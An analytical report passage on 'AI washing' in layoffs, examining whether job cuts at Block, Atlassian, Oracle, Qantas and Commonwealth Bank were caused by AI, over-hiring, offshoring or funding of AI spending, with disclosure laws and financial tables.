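Layoff notices are much better at recording facts that someone can check. In a notice to Washington State on November 2, 2026, Amazon listed 95 layoffs, with departures between December 7 and January 25. KIRO 7 reported the towns involved, and an Amazon spokesperson said the layoffs were part of cuts the company had already announced. Former employees or state officials could dispute any of this if it were wrong, but they would find it much harder to dispute a blank box about automation.

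### Proposals for wider reporting

By December 2026 three states required employers to disclose AI's part in layoffs, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's version on September 30. *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, an analysis by the employment law firm Littler, explains that employers must make extra disclosures when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, relocation or termination. The law did not change the penalties or the size of layoff that requires a notice. "Caused" is a stricter test than New York's "contributed", so a company with several reasons for a layoff may find it easier to leave AI out of a California notice.

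New York's legislature passed a broader bill in June 2026 that would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report every year on how AI affects their hiring and business practices, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026) describes a later event where the sponsors urged Hochul to sign it. The annual reports could cover jobs that companies never advertise, where Lisa Simon of Revelio Labs thinks AI has most of its effect.

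Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. It would require large companies and federal agencies to tell the Department of Labor how many people they have laid off, and how many positions they have left unfilled, because of AI.

All of these rules leave the employer to judge what AI caused. At Amazon, Jassy would have to decide how many of the 30,000 jobs would have survived if the company had not been spending heavily on AI and expecting it to do more of the work, and he may not know. Regulators would get more reliable answers by asking which tasks software had taken over, how many people used to do them, and how many employees and contractors still did them.

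## Block: cutting nearly half the staff

On February 26, 2026, seven weeks after the Oxford Economics briefing, Jack Dorsey announced that Block would shrink from over 10,000 employees to just under 6,000. Block owns Square, which processes card payments for small businesses, and Cash App, which people use to send, spend and borrow money. Dorsey told investors that AI was the reason for the layoffs, whereas Amazon's chief executive told investors that AI was not really the reason for his. Critics quickly replied that Dorsey was only undoing his own over-hiring during the pandemic, and he admitted that there had been some.

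### What Dorsey announced

In Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter*, Dorsey wrote that a "significantly smaller team" using the company's AI tools could "do more and do it better". He expected most companies to make similar changes within a year. The letter did not mention over-hiring. Founder Reports' *AI Layoffs by Company* (2026) quotes him telling analysts that AI models had become "an order of magnitude more capable" in December 2025, two months before the cut.

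Weak demand was not the cause. Block's gross profit rose 17% in 2025 to $10.36 billion, and its operating income was $1.71 billion. The company also spent $2.3 billion buying back its own shares that year. Nor does Block seem to have needed the wages to pay for data centers, since it spent only $155 million on property and equipment. (That figure leaves out what it pays to use other companies' AI models.)

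Investors liked the news, but Block had published good results at the same time and raised its forecast for 2026 gross profit from the $11.98 billion it gave in November to $12.2 billion. The shares rose from a close of $54.53 to nearly $69 in after-hours trading, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2026). They ended the next day almost 17% higher.

The savings alone could also explain the rise. Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again* reports that Block later put them at $800 million to $900 million a year. The one-day gain added about $5.7 billion to Block's value, or roughly nine years of those savings after tax. Investors could reasonably pay that much for lasting savings, whatever the reason for the cuts, if they believed Block could manage without the 4,000 people. The AI explanation may have helped persuade them that it could.

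InTickers' *Block, Inc. (XYZ) Stock Analysis* puts the share price at $84.04 in early November, 54% above its level before the announcement. Block had reported three more quarters of growth by then, so the layoffs can't explain the whole increase.

### Testing the over-hiring explanation

In a post on X quoted by VentureBeat, Will Slaughter pointed out that Block's staff had more than tripled, from 3,900 in December 2019 to 12,500 in December 2022. He said the layoffs unwound less than half of a "COVID overhiring binge". Dorsey replied that Block had over-hired because he "incorrectly built 2 separate company structures", one for Square and one for Cash App, but that the company had corrected this in mid-2024.

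One test is how many people Block would employ if its staff had grown as fast as its business since 2019. Gross profit is a better measure of the business than revenue, because revenue includes large sums from reselling bitcoin. Gross profit is revenue minus the direct costs of providing the services, which exclude most wages.

Block's chief financial officer, Amrita Ahuja, said that gross profit per employee was about $500,000 in 2019 and stayed near that level while the company grew to around 13,000 people (Estrada, 2026, *Block’s CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months*). The table's gross profit estimates for 2019 and 2022 are based on that rounded figure. The headcounts for those years come from Slaughter, the 2024 headcount from Morningstar's *Block Inc*, and the 2025 headcount from Block's annual filing.

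| End of year | Employees | Gross profit | Per employee | Employees at the 2019 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3,900 | About $1.95 billion | $500,000 | 3,900 |
| 2022 | 12,500 | About $6.3 billion | $500,000 | 12,500 |
| 2024 | 11,372 | $8.9 billion | $780,000 | 17,800 |
| 2025 | 10,205 | $10.36 billion | $1.02 million | 20,700 |
| 2026, as planned in February | Under 6,000 | $12.2 billion | Over $2 million | 24,400 |

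If staff had kept pace with gross profit since 2019, Block would have had about 20,700 employees at the end of 2025, twice the 10,205 it had. Allowing for inflation of roughly a quarter since 2019 lowers the figure to about 16,600. Starting from 2022 gives the same answer as starting from 2019, and starting from 2024 gives about 13,200. Block doesn't look overstaffed from any of these starting years, so on this test over-hiring explains none of the cut.

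But the test also finds no over-hiring in 2022, when staff and gross profit had both roughly tripled. Dorsey, though, told employees in late 2023 that the growth of the company had "far outpaced the growth of our business and revenue" (Fortune, 2024). The test is too lenient because a payments company should not need three times the staff to earn three times the gross profit. Software that serves one million customers can usually serve two million without twice as many engineers.

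Lending makes the problem worse. Block's financial solutions category, which includes its consumer loans, produced 68% of the growth in gross profit between the fourth quarters of 2024 and 2025. A company can lend far more without hiring many more people, and Block calculates gross profit without subtracting the loans that customers fail to repay.

A stricter test allows the added business to need fewer people than the original business did. Block's gross profit grew by about $8.4 billion between 2019 and 2025. The next table shows how many employees it would have needed at the end of 2025, without help from AI, under different assumptions about that growth.

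| Staff needed per added dollar of gross profit, compared with 2019 | Employees needed | Share of the cut due to over-hiring |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 20,700 | None |
| Half | 12,300 | None |
| A quarter | 8,100 | Half |
| An eighth | 6,000 | All |

So over-hiring was the main cause only if the business added since 2019 should have needed less than a quarter as many people per dollar as the business Block already had. That is possible for a company whose growth comes largely from lending, but a much stronger claim than Slaughter's observation that the staff had tripled. His comparison omits that gross profit had grown more than fivefold by 2025 and that Block had already shed about 2,300 people since 2022.

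Ahuja told critics to "look at the data", meaning the rise in gross profit per employee to $1 million in 2025 and about $2 million in 2026. The increase in 2026 is mostly a result of the layoffs, since Block would have reached about $1.2 million with its staff unchanged. The earlier rise could also reflect an overstaffed company cutting jobs. Gross profit per employee had already reached $780,000 by the end of 2024, when Goose, the AI agent Block built for its employees, had been in use for only a few months.

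Shortly before the announcement, on February 7, Mascarenhas and Mason (2026) reported in *Dorsey’s Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push* that up to a tenth of employees could lose their jobs in performance reviews. That would be about 1,000 people, a quarter of the eventual cut. Most of them must still have been at the company on February 26, because Dorsey said then that it had more than 10,000 employees. These jobs were probably at risk whatever he decided about AI.

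Writer and investor Om Malik (2026) thought Dorsey's reply to Slaughter refuted the AI explanation, calling it a confession of "a structural mistake" by a chief executive who was presenting the repair as an AI transformation. But Dorsey had said the repair was complete, and there is some support for this. Fortune (2024) reported that in July 2024 he announced Block would remove the divisions between its business units and organize everyone by function. However, merging two structures on paper does not remove the duplicate jobs, and Block cut another 931 roles in March 2025, well after the supposed correction.

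### What the AI tools could do by February

Ahuja told analysts in Block's prepared remarks that production code shipped per engineer had risen more than 40% since September. She told Estrada that building a model to assess lending risk used to take a full quarter, and that employees had built one in a fraction of that time.

A 40% gain is too small to explain the layoffs. If every employee had become 40% more productive, about 7,300 people could have done the work of 10,205, but Block kept fewer than 6,000 and expected its business to grow by 18%. The 40% figure also covers only engineers, and writing code is only part of their job. There is no reason to think that staff in sales or compliance had gained as much.

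Ahuja said that some of the company's automation projects were "nearly fully rolled out" and others were at an earlier stage. She also acknowledged to Estrada that the remaining employees would have to take on more work in the near term. If AI had already been doing the work of those who left, there would have been little extra work. Both remarks suggest that Block made a good part of the layoff because it expected AI to take over the work later.

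Bersin's *Is Block’s Decision To Layoff 40% of Its Workforce A Bellwether* cites Business Insider interviews with seven employees, none of whom was clear about how the new arrangement would work. Seven is a tiny sample, and staff often learn little about a reorganization in its first days. Still, if AI had taken over their colleagues' work, one might expect them to have noticed.

Fortune (2026) reported on a woman who lost her job weeks after joining Block to build AI. She was not a pandemic hire. Her case also fits poorly with Ahuja's description of the layoffs as the result of a "two-year journey", because a company that had long planned to cut two-fifths of its staff would have had little reason to recruit her. It fits better with Dorsey deciding quickly after the models improved in December.

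### Block after the layoffs

Block's business did not visibly suffer from the layoffs. Its gross profit grew 27% in the first quarter of 2026 and 22% in the third, and by November it had raised its forecast for the year to $12.63 billion. It made an operating loss of $172 million in the first quarter. Restructuring charges for the February plan totaled $495 million through September, but the projected savings would cover them in about seven months.

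These results do little to settle the argument, because Block would do fine without the 4,000 people whether they had been surplus since the pandemic or AI had taken over their work.

In Block's *Form 8-K* (2026), Dorsey reported that code changes per engineer in mid-April were more than 2.5 times their January level. If Block had cut engineers in the same proportion as other staff, it was making about 50% more total changes with two-fifths fewer engineers. Removing surplus engineers would not normally raise the total, so this is the best evidence that the AI tools made a real difference. But engineers who use AI may also split their work into more and smaller changes, and AI was making 15% of the changes almost by itself.

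Dorsey also wrote that incidents per code change were down more than 40% from the previous quarter, which he credited to a general effort on reliability as well as AI. Because Block was making many more changes, the total number of incidents may have fallen much less, or not at all. The figure also doesn't cover customer support.

In August, Dorsey was still saying that Block shipped products faster with the smaller staff and that other companies could copy the approach (Adams, 2026, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*).

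Block's adjusted operating income, which excludes restructuring and legal charges, rose 92% to $923 million in the third quarter. Block estimates its savings at $200 million to $225 million a quarter, about half of the $443 million increase. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026), however, attributed the increase almost entirely to Cash App's lending.

Block has continued to hire in some areas, though this is different from rehiring people to do the work it had cut. Ahuja said in March that there was no hard cap on headcount and that she expected to recruit salespeople and AI engineers. The company enlarged its field sales team in the first quarter.

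On November 4, Block told more employees it was eliminating their jobs. In February, Dorsey had justified a single large layoff by writing that repeated rounds were "destructive to morale, to focus, and to the trust" of customers and shareholders. Baller Alert, relying on Business Insider's reporting, says the new cuts affected customer operations, risk operations and a training and content group. Block did not disclose how many people were leaving.

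The internal message referred to "using better tools to handle routine tasks" but did not specifically mention AI. It still describes something closer to replacement than Dorsey's February letter did, because it names the departments and the kind of work. A count of AI-attributed layoffs could easily omit it.

The emphasis in Dorsey's account of the February layoffs has also changed. Qué!'s *Jack Dorsey despidos* (2026), a Spanish news story from December, reports him attributing them to a chain of command that slowed the flow of information. This explanation resembles Amazon's and is not entirely new, since his original note to staff mentioned "smaller and flatter teams", but a company can remove managers without AI. Ahuja still connected the two in October, when she suggested that AI agents could start to appear on organization charts (Rogelberg, 2026, *Tech companies are overhauling company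 structures to justify AI spending*).

### If both causes were at work

Over-hiring may help explain why Dorsey could make such a large cut, but it cannot explain why he made it in February 2026, when most of the pandemic hiring was more than three years old. The improvement in AI models could explain the timing. So could a disappointing share price, which Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) mentions as the background to the company's restructuring since 2024.

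The two causes can also overlap, making it impossible to divide the jobs between them. Suppose Block could have managed with 10% fewer people without AI, and AI then made everyone 40% more productive. Together these would reduce the staff it needed from 10,205 to about 6,560. Counting the efficiency cut first attributes about 1,000 of the lost jobs to it and 2,600 to AI, while counting AI first attributes about 700 to the efficiency cut and 2,900 to AI. Neither order is more correct, because some of the jobs were both unnecessary and automatable.

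Even under these generous assumptions, Block cut over 500 jobs in the hope of further gains, and more once its expected growth is included. Challenger recorded 4,680 AI-attributed job cuts that February, so it probably attributed most or all of Block's cuts to AI.

Block is therefore a doubtful example of AI washing. Over-hiring could have been the main cause of the cuts, but only if the company should have needed very few extra staff to grow as it did. The case supports a milder version of what Oxford Economics suspected, because Dorsey left a less flattering explanation for some of the surplus staff out of his letter to shareholders and mentioned it only after a critic did.

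## Atlassian and Oracle: cutting staff to pay for AI

Block spent little on equipment, so the argument over its layoffs was about whether AI could do the work of the people who left. At Atlassian and Oracle, the cost of AI is another possible reason for the layoffs. Oxford Economics suggested in its January briefing that companies moving money from staff to AI might explain why unemployment had risen more in sectors that use more AI. Lichtenberg's Fortune article and Oxford Economics' public summary both left this out.

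### How AI can cost jobs without doing anyone's work

Suppose a company wants to spend $10 million a year on AI, but its investors will not accept lower profits. To pay for the AI, it dismisses 50 people who each cost $200,000 a year. Their colleagues take over some of the work and the rest goes undone. The AI does something unrelated. It has not replaced the 50 people, but it is a real cause of the layoff because the company would have kept them if it had not wanted the AI. A company that was AI washing would have dismissed them even with no AI budget.

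If AI becomes cheaper, companies have more reason to replace people whose jobs it can do, but they need to cut fewer staff to pay for it. If the company in the example could buy the same AI for $5 million, it would need to dismiss only 25 people.

The example depends on the investors' refusal. A company that can raise money cheaply can pay for both useful employees and useful AI. So an employer that cuts jobs to fund AI either finds money hard or expensive to raise, or has decided that those employees were not worth their wages. In the latter case, over-hiring may better explain the cuts.

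### Atlassian's 1,600 jobs

When Atlassian cut customer service jobs in 2025, it denied that AI played any part. Klarna and Salesforce were saying that AI had taken over this kind of work, so Atlassian could easily have said the same.

On March 11, 2026, Atlassian's chief executive, Mike Cannon-Brookes, announced that the company would cut about 1,600 jobs, a tenth of its staff. In a published letter to employees, he wrote that the purpose was to "self-fund further investment in AI and enterprise sales", meaning sales to large organizations (Atlassian, 2026). The Financial Times ended its quotation at "AI", which made the cuts sound more closely tied to AI than they were. Cannon-Brookes also wanted Atlassian to become consistently profitable sooner. The savings have to be divided between these aims, since money spent on AI or sales does not add to that year's profit.

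He wrote that Atlassian's approach was not to replace people with AI, but that it would be "disingenuous to pretend" AI did not change the number of roles the company needed in certain areas, which he did not name.

Remote Work Life Podcast's *Atlassian’s AI Pivot* reports that more than 900 of the lost roles were in research and development, which would be over half. AI is good at writing code, so it could have replaced some of these workers. But Cannon-Brookes had earlier argued that Atlassian would employ more engineers in five years, according to The Next Web's *Atlassian is cutting 1,600 jobs and replacing its CTO* (2026). If he still believed that, he probably had a reason other than AI replacing them to cut so many in March.

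Atlassian's falling share price is the most obvious alternative explanation for the layoffs. The Next Web reports that the shares had lost more than half their value since January, in a sell-off driven by fears that AI agents would make business software obsolete. In February the company suddenly stopped hiring engineers and withdrew job offers, according to HRD's *Atlassian cuts workforce by 10% due to AI investment*. That fits an urgent need to save money at least as well as it fits a discovery that AI could do the work.

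Weak demand is a less likely explanation. Bloomberg's *Atlassian to Reduce 1,600 Jobs in the Latest AI-Linked Cuts* (2026) mentions an industry slowdown since the pandemic, but Cannon-Brookes reported that Atlassian's cloud revenue growth had accelerated to more than 25%. AI may therefore have contributed to the layoffs by frightening investors, before it had taken the company's customers or its employees' work. A low share price makes it more expensive to raise money by selling shares and gives executives a reason to show profits quickly.

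Cannon-Brookes's letter contains no figure for the savings or for the AI budget. The cuts would save about $320 million a year at the $200,000 per job implied by Peter Cappelli's estimate for Meta. CRN's *Atlassian Plans 1,600 Layoffs With Savings Shift To AI, Enterprise Sales* (2026) puts the one-off cost at $225 million to $236 million, which the savings would cover in about nine months. If the announcement was meant to impress investors, it had little effect at first. Ekpotu's *More Tech Layoffs* (2026) reports that the shares rose nearly 2% in extended trading. They would have had to double to regain their January price.

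*The AI layoff question* (Duneja, 2026), an article about AI washing, mentions Atlassian. The term "AI washing" does not fit the company well, because Cannon-Brookes also openly gave the less flattering reasons for the cuts. He told staff in a video message that the company was focused on "staying disciplined on costs", according to Information Age.

### Oracle's 21,000 jobs

Oracle sells databases, business software and, increasingly, computing power for AI. Cyprus Mail (2026) reported that its workforce fell by 13%, from about 162,000 to 141,000, in the fiscal year that ended on May 31, 2026. The Irish Times reported that Oracle cut 21,000 roles because it was investing more in AI. But 21,000 is the net change in headcount, which also reflects resignations and new hires, so Oracle may have dismissed more or fewer people than that.

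In its *Form 10-K* (2026), an annual report to US regulators, Oracle listed management changes, product changes, performance issues, new strategies and acquisitions as reasons for adjusting its workforce. It added that adopting AI across its operations had also led to reductions, which suggests replacement or something close to it. Elsewhere in the report, Oracle wrote that it had offset some of the savings from its restructuring by investing in its cloud business, including infrastructure. That comes close to describing budget reallocation, but Oracle did not write that it had cut jobs to build data centers.

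Outside observers were blunter. Constellation Research, a technology research firm, wrote that Oracle was "clearly choosing GPUs over people" (GPUs are the chips that run most AI models). The Next Web's *Oracle’s workforce shrank by about 13% as it bankrolls its AI buildout* (2026) said the cash was "redirected" into data centers.

Constellation Research also suggested that Oracle might simply be shrinking after buying Cerner, a health-records company. The acquisition probably explains less of the 2026 cuts than of earlier ones, because Oracle attributed its previous restructuring plan partly to acquisitions and had largely finished that plan by May 2025.

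Oracle cut staff while demand for its services was growing. Its revenue rose 17% in the year of the layoffs, and its contracted but not yet earned revenue grew from $138 billion to $638 billion. To earn that money, it must first build or rent an enormous number of data centers.

In March 2026, shortly before the layoffs, analysts expected Oracle's operations to bring in $22.3 billion of cash that fiscal year, according to Fortune (2026). Oracle had told investors to expect capital spending of $50 billion. The results were better than the analysts expected, but the gap was still very large:

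| Fiscal year to May 31 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | $18.7 billion | $20.8 billion | $32.0 billion |
| Capital spending | $6.9 billion | $21.2 billion | $55.7 billion |
| Free cash flow (the difference) | $11.8 billion | –$0.4 billion | –$23.7 billion |

Oracle's debt rose from $92.6 billion to $129.5 billion during fiscal 2026. It had also signed $260 billion in leases that had not yet begun, nearly all for data centers. Goldman Sachs had found fast-growing debt and interest costs at other companies that announced layoffs.

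Oracle has other ways to pay for chips. It reported with its annual results that customers had prepaid for or supplied hardware worth $75 billion (Oracle, 2026). In the quarter to the end of August, it raised $20 billion by selling shares, and its free cash flow was still negative $5 billion (Oracle, 2026).

Many Oracle employees in the US, India, Canada and Mexico learned that they had lost their jobs from emails sent before the working day began. One of them, a strategist who had worked there for more than a decade, told the Financial Times under the name Lindsay that the company had pressured staff to use AI and was "using us to train something" that would eventually replace them. Her account suggests that Oracle was replacing staff with AI, or at least hoped to. But she could not know whether AI took over her work after she left, or how much the cost of data centers influenced the decision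 to cut jobs. She is also in a legal dispute with Oracle.

### How much of the AI spending the wages could cover

Oracle's accounts allow a rough estimate of the savings. In May 2026 it had 113,000 employees in research, services, sales and administration. Those functions cost $20.4 billion over the year, excluding pay in shares, or about $180,000 per employee. Employing someone probably costs less than that, because the total includes computers, outside contractors and marketing. At $180,000 each, having 21,000 fewer employees would save about $3.8 billion a year.

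The investment bank TD Cowen had a much higher estimate, that Oracle might cut up to 30,000 jobs and free $8 billion to $10 billion of cash flow (Capacity, 2026). That is at least $267,000 per job, which seems too high for a company with about two-thirds of its employees outside the US. Even $10 billion is far less than the $156 billion of capital spending that TD Cowen thought Oracle's contract with OpenAI alone could require.

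The table compares the $3.8 billion with several measures of Oracle's spending. The annual lease cost assumes equal payments over 15 to 19 years, the range of terms Oracle gives. The interest figure comes from the rates on the $43 billion of bonds Oracle issued in fiscal 2026.

| Oracle's AI-related costs | Amount | Share that $3.8 billion would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending in fiscal 2026 | $55.7 billion | 7% |
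| Shortfall in free cash flow | $23.7 billion | 16% |
| Leases not yet begun, per year | $14–17 billion | 22–28% |
| Capital spending spread over six years, per year | $9.3 billion | 41% |
| Interest on the year's new bonds, per year | $2.4 billion | All of it |

Oracle's layoffs could not have paid for the data centers. They may have used more cash than they saved in fiscal 2026, because Oracle paid $1.3 billion in restructuring costs and many of the people who left had been on the payroll for most of the year. Oracle raised $20 billion by selling shares over the summer, which was more than five years of the estimated savings from the layoffs.

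The layoffs make more sense as a way to support Oracle's debt. Lenders and shareholders fund the construction, and a smaller payroll helps Oracle pay the interest until the data centers earn revenue. The savings are large enough to make a difference to those payments.

However, linking the layoffs to one particular expense is partly a matter of choice. Oracle also paid its shareholders $5.8 billion in dividends that year, about one and a half times the estimated savings, so one could just as fairly say that it cut staff to pay dividends.

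Comparing Oracle's layoffs with what it would have done without AI spending is a better way to judge whether that spending caused them. Oracle spent $404 million on restructuring in fiscal 2024, when it had $11.8 billion of free cash flow, and $299 million in fiscal 2025. If $300 million to $400 million is normal, Oracle would have spent about a fifth of fiscal 2026's $1.8 billion anyway. Spending on data centers is the most likely reason for much of the rest, but Oracle may also have found more work that AI could do.

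### Autodesk and Meta

In a smaller layoff in January 2026, Autodesk, which makes design software, announced 1,000 job cuts, mostly in sales, and said it was redirecting investment to AI. Two months later, Atlassian cut mainly research and development jobs and put some of the savings into sales. If the companies had been choosing jobs that AI could do, one might expect their choices to be more alike, so their different plans for growth are a simpler explanation.

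Meta cut about 1,000 jobs from its metaverse division, which develops virtual worlds, as it moved funding to AI devices. It might have made these cuts even without AI, because of disappointment with the metaverse. If each job cost $200,000 a year, the cuts would save $200 million a year, less than 0.2% of the $120 billion that Cappelli says Meta is investing in AI. Meta hardly needed those savings to pay for its AI plans, so the cuts look more like the end of a disappointing project than a way to raise money.

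### Whether such cuts are "because of AI"

Andy Challenger distinguishes between shifting budgets to AI and replacing workers with it, although his firm's AI category covers both. According to Search Engine Journal (2026), he said in April that companies were moving budgets to AI "at the expense of jobs", while "the actual replacing of roles" was visible in technology companies, where AI could do some of the coding.

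It is fair to say that a company cut jobs because of AI if it would have kept those employees without the AI spending. That is probably true of most of Oracle's layoffs and some of Atlassian's, but doubtful for Meta's. Even then, people will tend to take "because of AI" to mean that AI now does the work those employees did.

Oracle's operating expenses rose 18% in the year of the layoffs. The company is replacing wages, which it can cut again if business turns bad, with interest and rent that it will owe for many years whether or not its customers still want the computing power. The layoffs help it make those payments, but the plan as a whole makes the company riskier. An investor who thinks Oracle has automated 21,000 jobs would miss that risk and expect costs to fall.

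A layoff that pays for data centers is not evidence that AI has made a worker's skills obsolete or that they need a new occupation. An employer with no data centers to pay for may still want the same skills. Finding such an employer can be hard when many companies are cutting staff at once, and Lindsay described the job market as "flooded with candidates". Oracle is unlikely to rehire former employees if AI disappoints, because it would still owe the interest and rent and would have less revenue to cover them.

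## Qantas and Commonwealth Bank: offshoring and a reversed cut

Australian unions say that when companies cut jobs and talk about AI, they are really offshoring the work, or moving it to staff or contractors in a lower-wage country. Offshoring can lower a company's wage bill. American employers rarely give it as a reason for job cuts, and it is not prominent in news accounts of the Oxford Economics briefing.

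### Qantas's contract with Accenture

On November 10, 2026, the airline Qantas announced it would cut about 850 office jobs over the coming years and hand the work to the consulting firm Accenture. Information Age's *Qantas to axe 850 jobs in AI overhaul* (2026) reports that the first changes will affect finance, procurement, human resources and marketing by mid-2027. Accenture's teams in India will do most of the work and some will stay in Australia, but the news reports don't give a number for either. Novaknown's *Qantas Hands 850 Office Jobs to Accenture's Teams in India* (2026) puts the cut at about 3% of the airline's 28,000 Australian employees.

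Qantas said that AI would transform the work "in time", but its chief executive, Vanessa Hudson, emphasized AI more when she explained the decision to staff. In an email quoted in The New Daily's *Union slams 'chilling' Qantas decision to cut 850 jobs* (2026), she wrote that leading organizations were already using technology and AI to change how they worked, and that "standing still is not an option for us."

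Uri Gal, a professor at the University of Sydney Business School, thinks this looks like conventional outsourcing (quoted in Jose and Chen, 2026, *Australian companies face ‘AI washing’ claims after wave of job cuts, offshoring*). If AI was making the jobs redundant, he asked, why did Qantas first need to transfer the work to another group of employees?

A firm that processes invoices for many clients can standardize the work and then automate it, and it may do both better than an airline. That could explain why Qantas would hire Accenture, but lower wages are the obvious reason to use teams in India.

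A company that expects AI to take over a job soon has less reason to move it abroad. If moving a job costs A$60,000 and saves A$40,000 a year, people must keep doing the work for at least 18 months for the move to pay for itself. Qantas's plan therefore makes most sense if the airline expects people to do much of this work for years.

Qantas also had an ordinary reason to save money. Its underlying pre-tax profit fell 13.8% to A$2.1 billion in the year to June 2026, a drop of about A$340 million. The New Daily reports that high fuel prices took A$420 million off the year's profit, more than the entire drop. Revenue rose 7.1%, so weak demand was not the problem.

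Qantas shares rose 6.34% on the day of the announcement, according to Novaknown. That fits the idea that investors like such news, but they would probably have welcomed cheaper office work without any mention of AI. Airline shares also move with the price of oil, so some of the rise may have been unrelated to the job cuts.

### The charge of "laundering", and Qantas's reply

The Australian Services Union, which represents the affected staff, accused Qantas of "using AI to launder their cuts to Australian jobs." Its assistant national secretary, Scott Cowen, also said Qantas had told the union earlier in the year that it had no plan to offshore jobs. In August, the Australian Financial Review had reported that the airline was in advanced talks to outsource up to 1,000 roles to India under the name "Project iQ". Information Age reported at the time that Qantas confirmed the talks, which were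 with Accenture, but said it had made no decision.

Qantas says its back-office systems and processes need rebuilding and that Accenture can help. Hudson said the two companies would redesign and simplify the work, and that the savings would let Qantas keep investing in customers and staff. The airline says it spends more than A$1 billion a year on technology, including a new product center in Adelaide. It promised to consult the unions, retrain people and move them into other jobs where possible, including new ones in Australia. It did not respond to Reuters' questions about AI washing.

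Qantas was mostly open about the cuts. On the first day, it disclosed the move to India and said that the automation would come later. But Hudson's email gave the pace of AI as a main reason for the cuts, although lower wages abroad explain them better. That fits the definition of AI washing reasonably well.

When Qantas cut head-office jobs in February 2026, the union suspected AI and the company denied that AI was responsible. Australian Aviation (2026) quotes the union's Angus McFarland saying that Qantas had refused to protect members against AI job losses in recent pay talks, and "now we know why." In November they swapped positions, with Qantas citing AI and the union calling that an excuse. The two rounds of cuts may well have had different causes. But a union that wants protection from AI has a reason to blame AI for job losses, and one trying to stop work going to India has a reason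 to blame offshoring, so the union's explanations need checking as well.

### Telstra and Coles

Accenture sells AI projects and also has large teams in India, so a client can buy automation and offshoring in the same contract. Telstra, a telecommunications company, formed a joint venture with Accenture in early 2025. Maguire (2026) describes it as a seven-year, A$700 million venture to speed up Telstra's use of AI. The venture has since cut jobs and moved some work to India. People Matters puts the reported job losses at more than 200. When a venture exists to introduce AI, a company can truthfully mention AI in its announcements even if most of the savings come from lower wages.

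Telstra has not always cited AI, though. When it planned more than 500 job cuts in 2025, it said its growing use of AI was not the reason, according to Information Age. The supermarket chain Coles announced its own partnership with Accenture in August 2026, along with hundreds of redundancies.

Jose and Chen report that other Australian companies have cut jobs at home while expanding in India, the Philippines and Vietnam, without mentioning AI. Companies evidently don't need AI as an excuse for offshoring, and nobody has counted how many use it that way.

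### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, started using an AI voice bot on its customer inquiry line in June 2025. The bot asked callers what they wanted and passed them to a suitable specialist when necessary, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. In July the bank told the Finance Sector Union it would cut 90 jobs, including 45 it planned to replace with the bot, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The union said this was the first time it had been told of job cuts because of AI.

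The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. Even if that was right, it does not obviously justify cutting 45 jobs. Forty-five people working 38 hours a week provide 1,710 hours, or about 51 minutes for each of those calls. If a call took ten minutes of staff time, the bot would have saved the work of about nine people. The bank may also have expected the bot to shorten other calls by sending customers to the right person, but the reported claim was only about the number of calls.

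Staff told the Finance Sector Union that calls were increasing. The union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* says that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. It also says that the bank repeatedly refused to be open about call volumes, so the union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. The union accused the bank there of failing to explain how it had decided that the jobs were redundant, according to *Bank forced to rehire workers after lying about chatbot productivity, union says*.

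The bank and its staff could both have been right about the calls. If the bot handled 2,000 calls a week while customers made 3,000 more than before, staff would have had 1,000 more to answer. The bank could truthfully claim that the bot had saved 2,000 calls, even though it needed more people. The number of calls a bot handles doesn't show whether the remaining staff can cope with the rest.

The bank backed down before the tribunal's next hearing. It said its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that this error meant the roles "were not redundant". It also apologized to the 45 employees. The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*, citing the Australian Financial Review, reports that the bank had to concede that calls had risen.

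Commonwealth Bank reversed the cut on August 21, 2025, though secondary accounts differ on the date. *Commonwealth Bank backtracks on AI job cuts, apologises for 'error'* (Chalmers, 2025) and *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* (Crozier, 2025) both reported it that day, and the Cootamundra Herald gives the same date. The union's undated statement mentions an upcoming hearing on Monday, August 25, which matches the 2025 calendar.

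According to Crozier, the bank kept the roles after a three-week review, and staff could choose to stay in their current jobs, move to another position or leave with a payment. The bank had canceled a planned cut, although some headlines said it had to "rehire" the workers. Klarna, by contrast, recruited new human agents after its chatbot had taken over much of the work.

### A mistake or a lie

In *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*, Julia Angrisano, the Finance Sector Union's national secretary, said the bank had tried "to dress up job cuts as innovation," almost the same phrase Oxford Economics used in its briefing five months later. Union members called the bank's claim about call volumes "an outright lie".

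The bank admitted only to a mistake. According to the union, managers said they had not properly considered that the increase in calls would continue for several months. If so, they knew calls were rising but expected the rise to be temporary. That is a poor reason to cut staff, and it makes the bank's public emphasis on falling calls look misleading. Still, the more likely explanation is that managers had too much confidence in the bot and counted its benefits too early. A bank that wanted a safe cover story would be unlikely to choose a claim that the affected employees could check from their own work.

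The union also suspected offshoring. Angrisano accused the bank of "sneakily offshoring work to India", according to Cyber Daily, and Information Age reported that the bank had been hiring more than 100 software engineers in India to replace Australians it had dismissed months before. Those jobs were separate from the 45 call-center roles, however, and the hiring does not show that the bank planned to send those roles abroad.

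The bank went on to announce in July 2026 that it would cut 176 technology and engineering roles, but denied that they were going overseas, according to iTnews' *CBA to cut 176 technology and engineering roles*. The union will find that denial harder to check, because engineers in Sydney can't tell who takes over a project as easily as call-center staff can tell that they are getting more calls.

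### Why the bank's explanation failed

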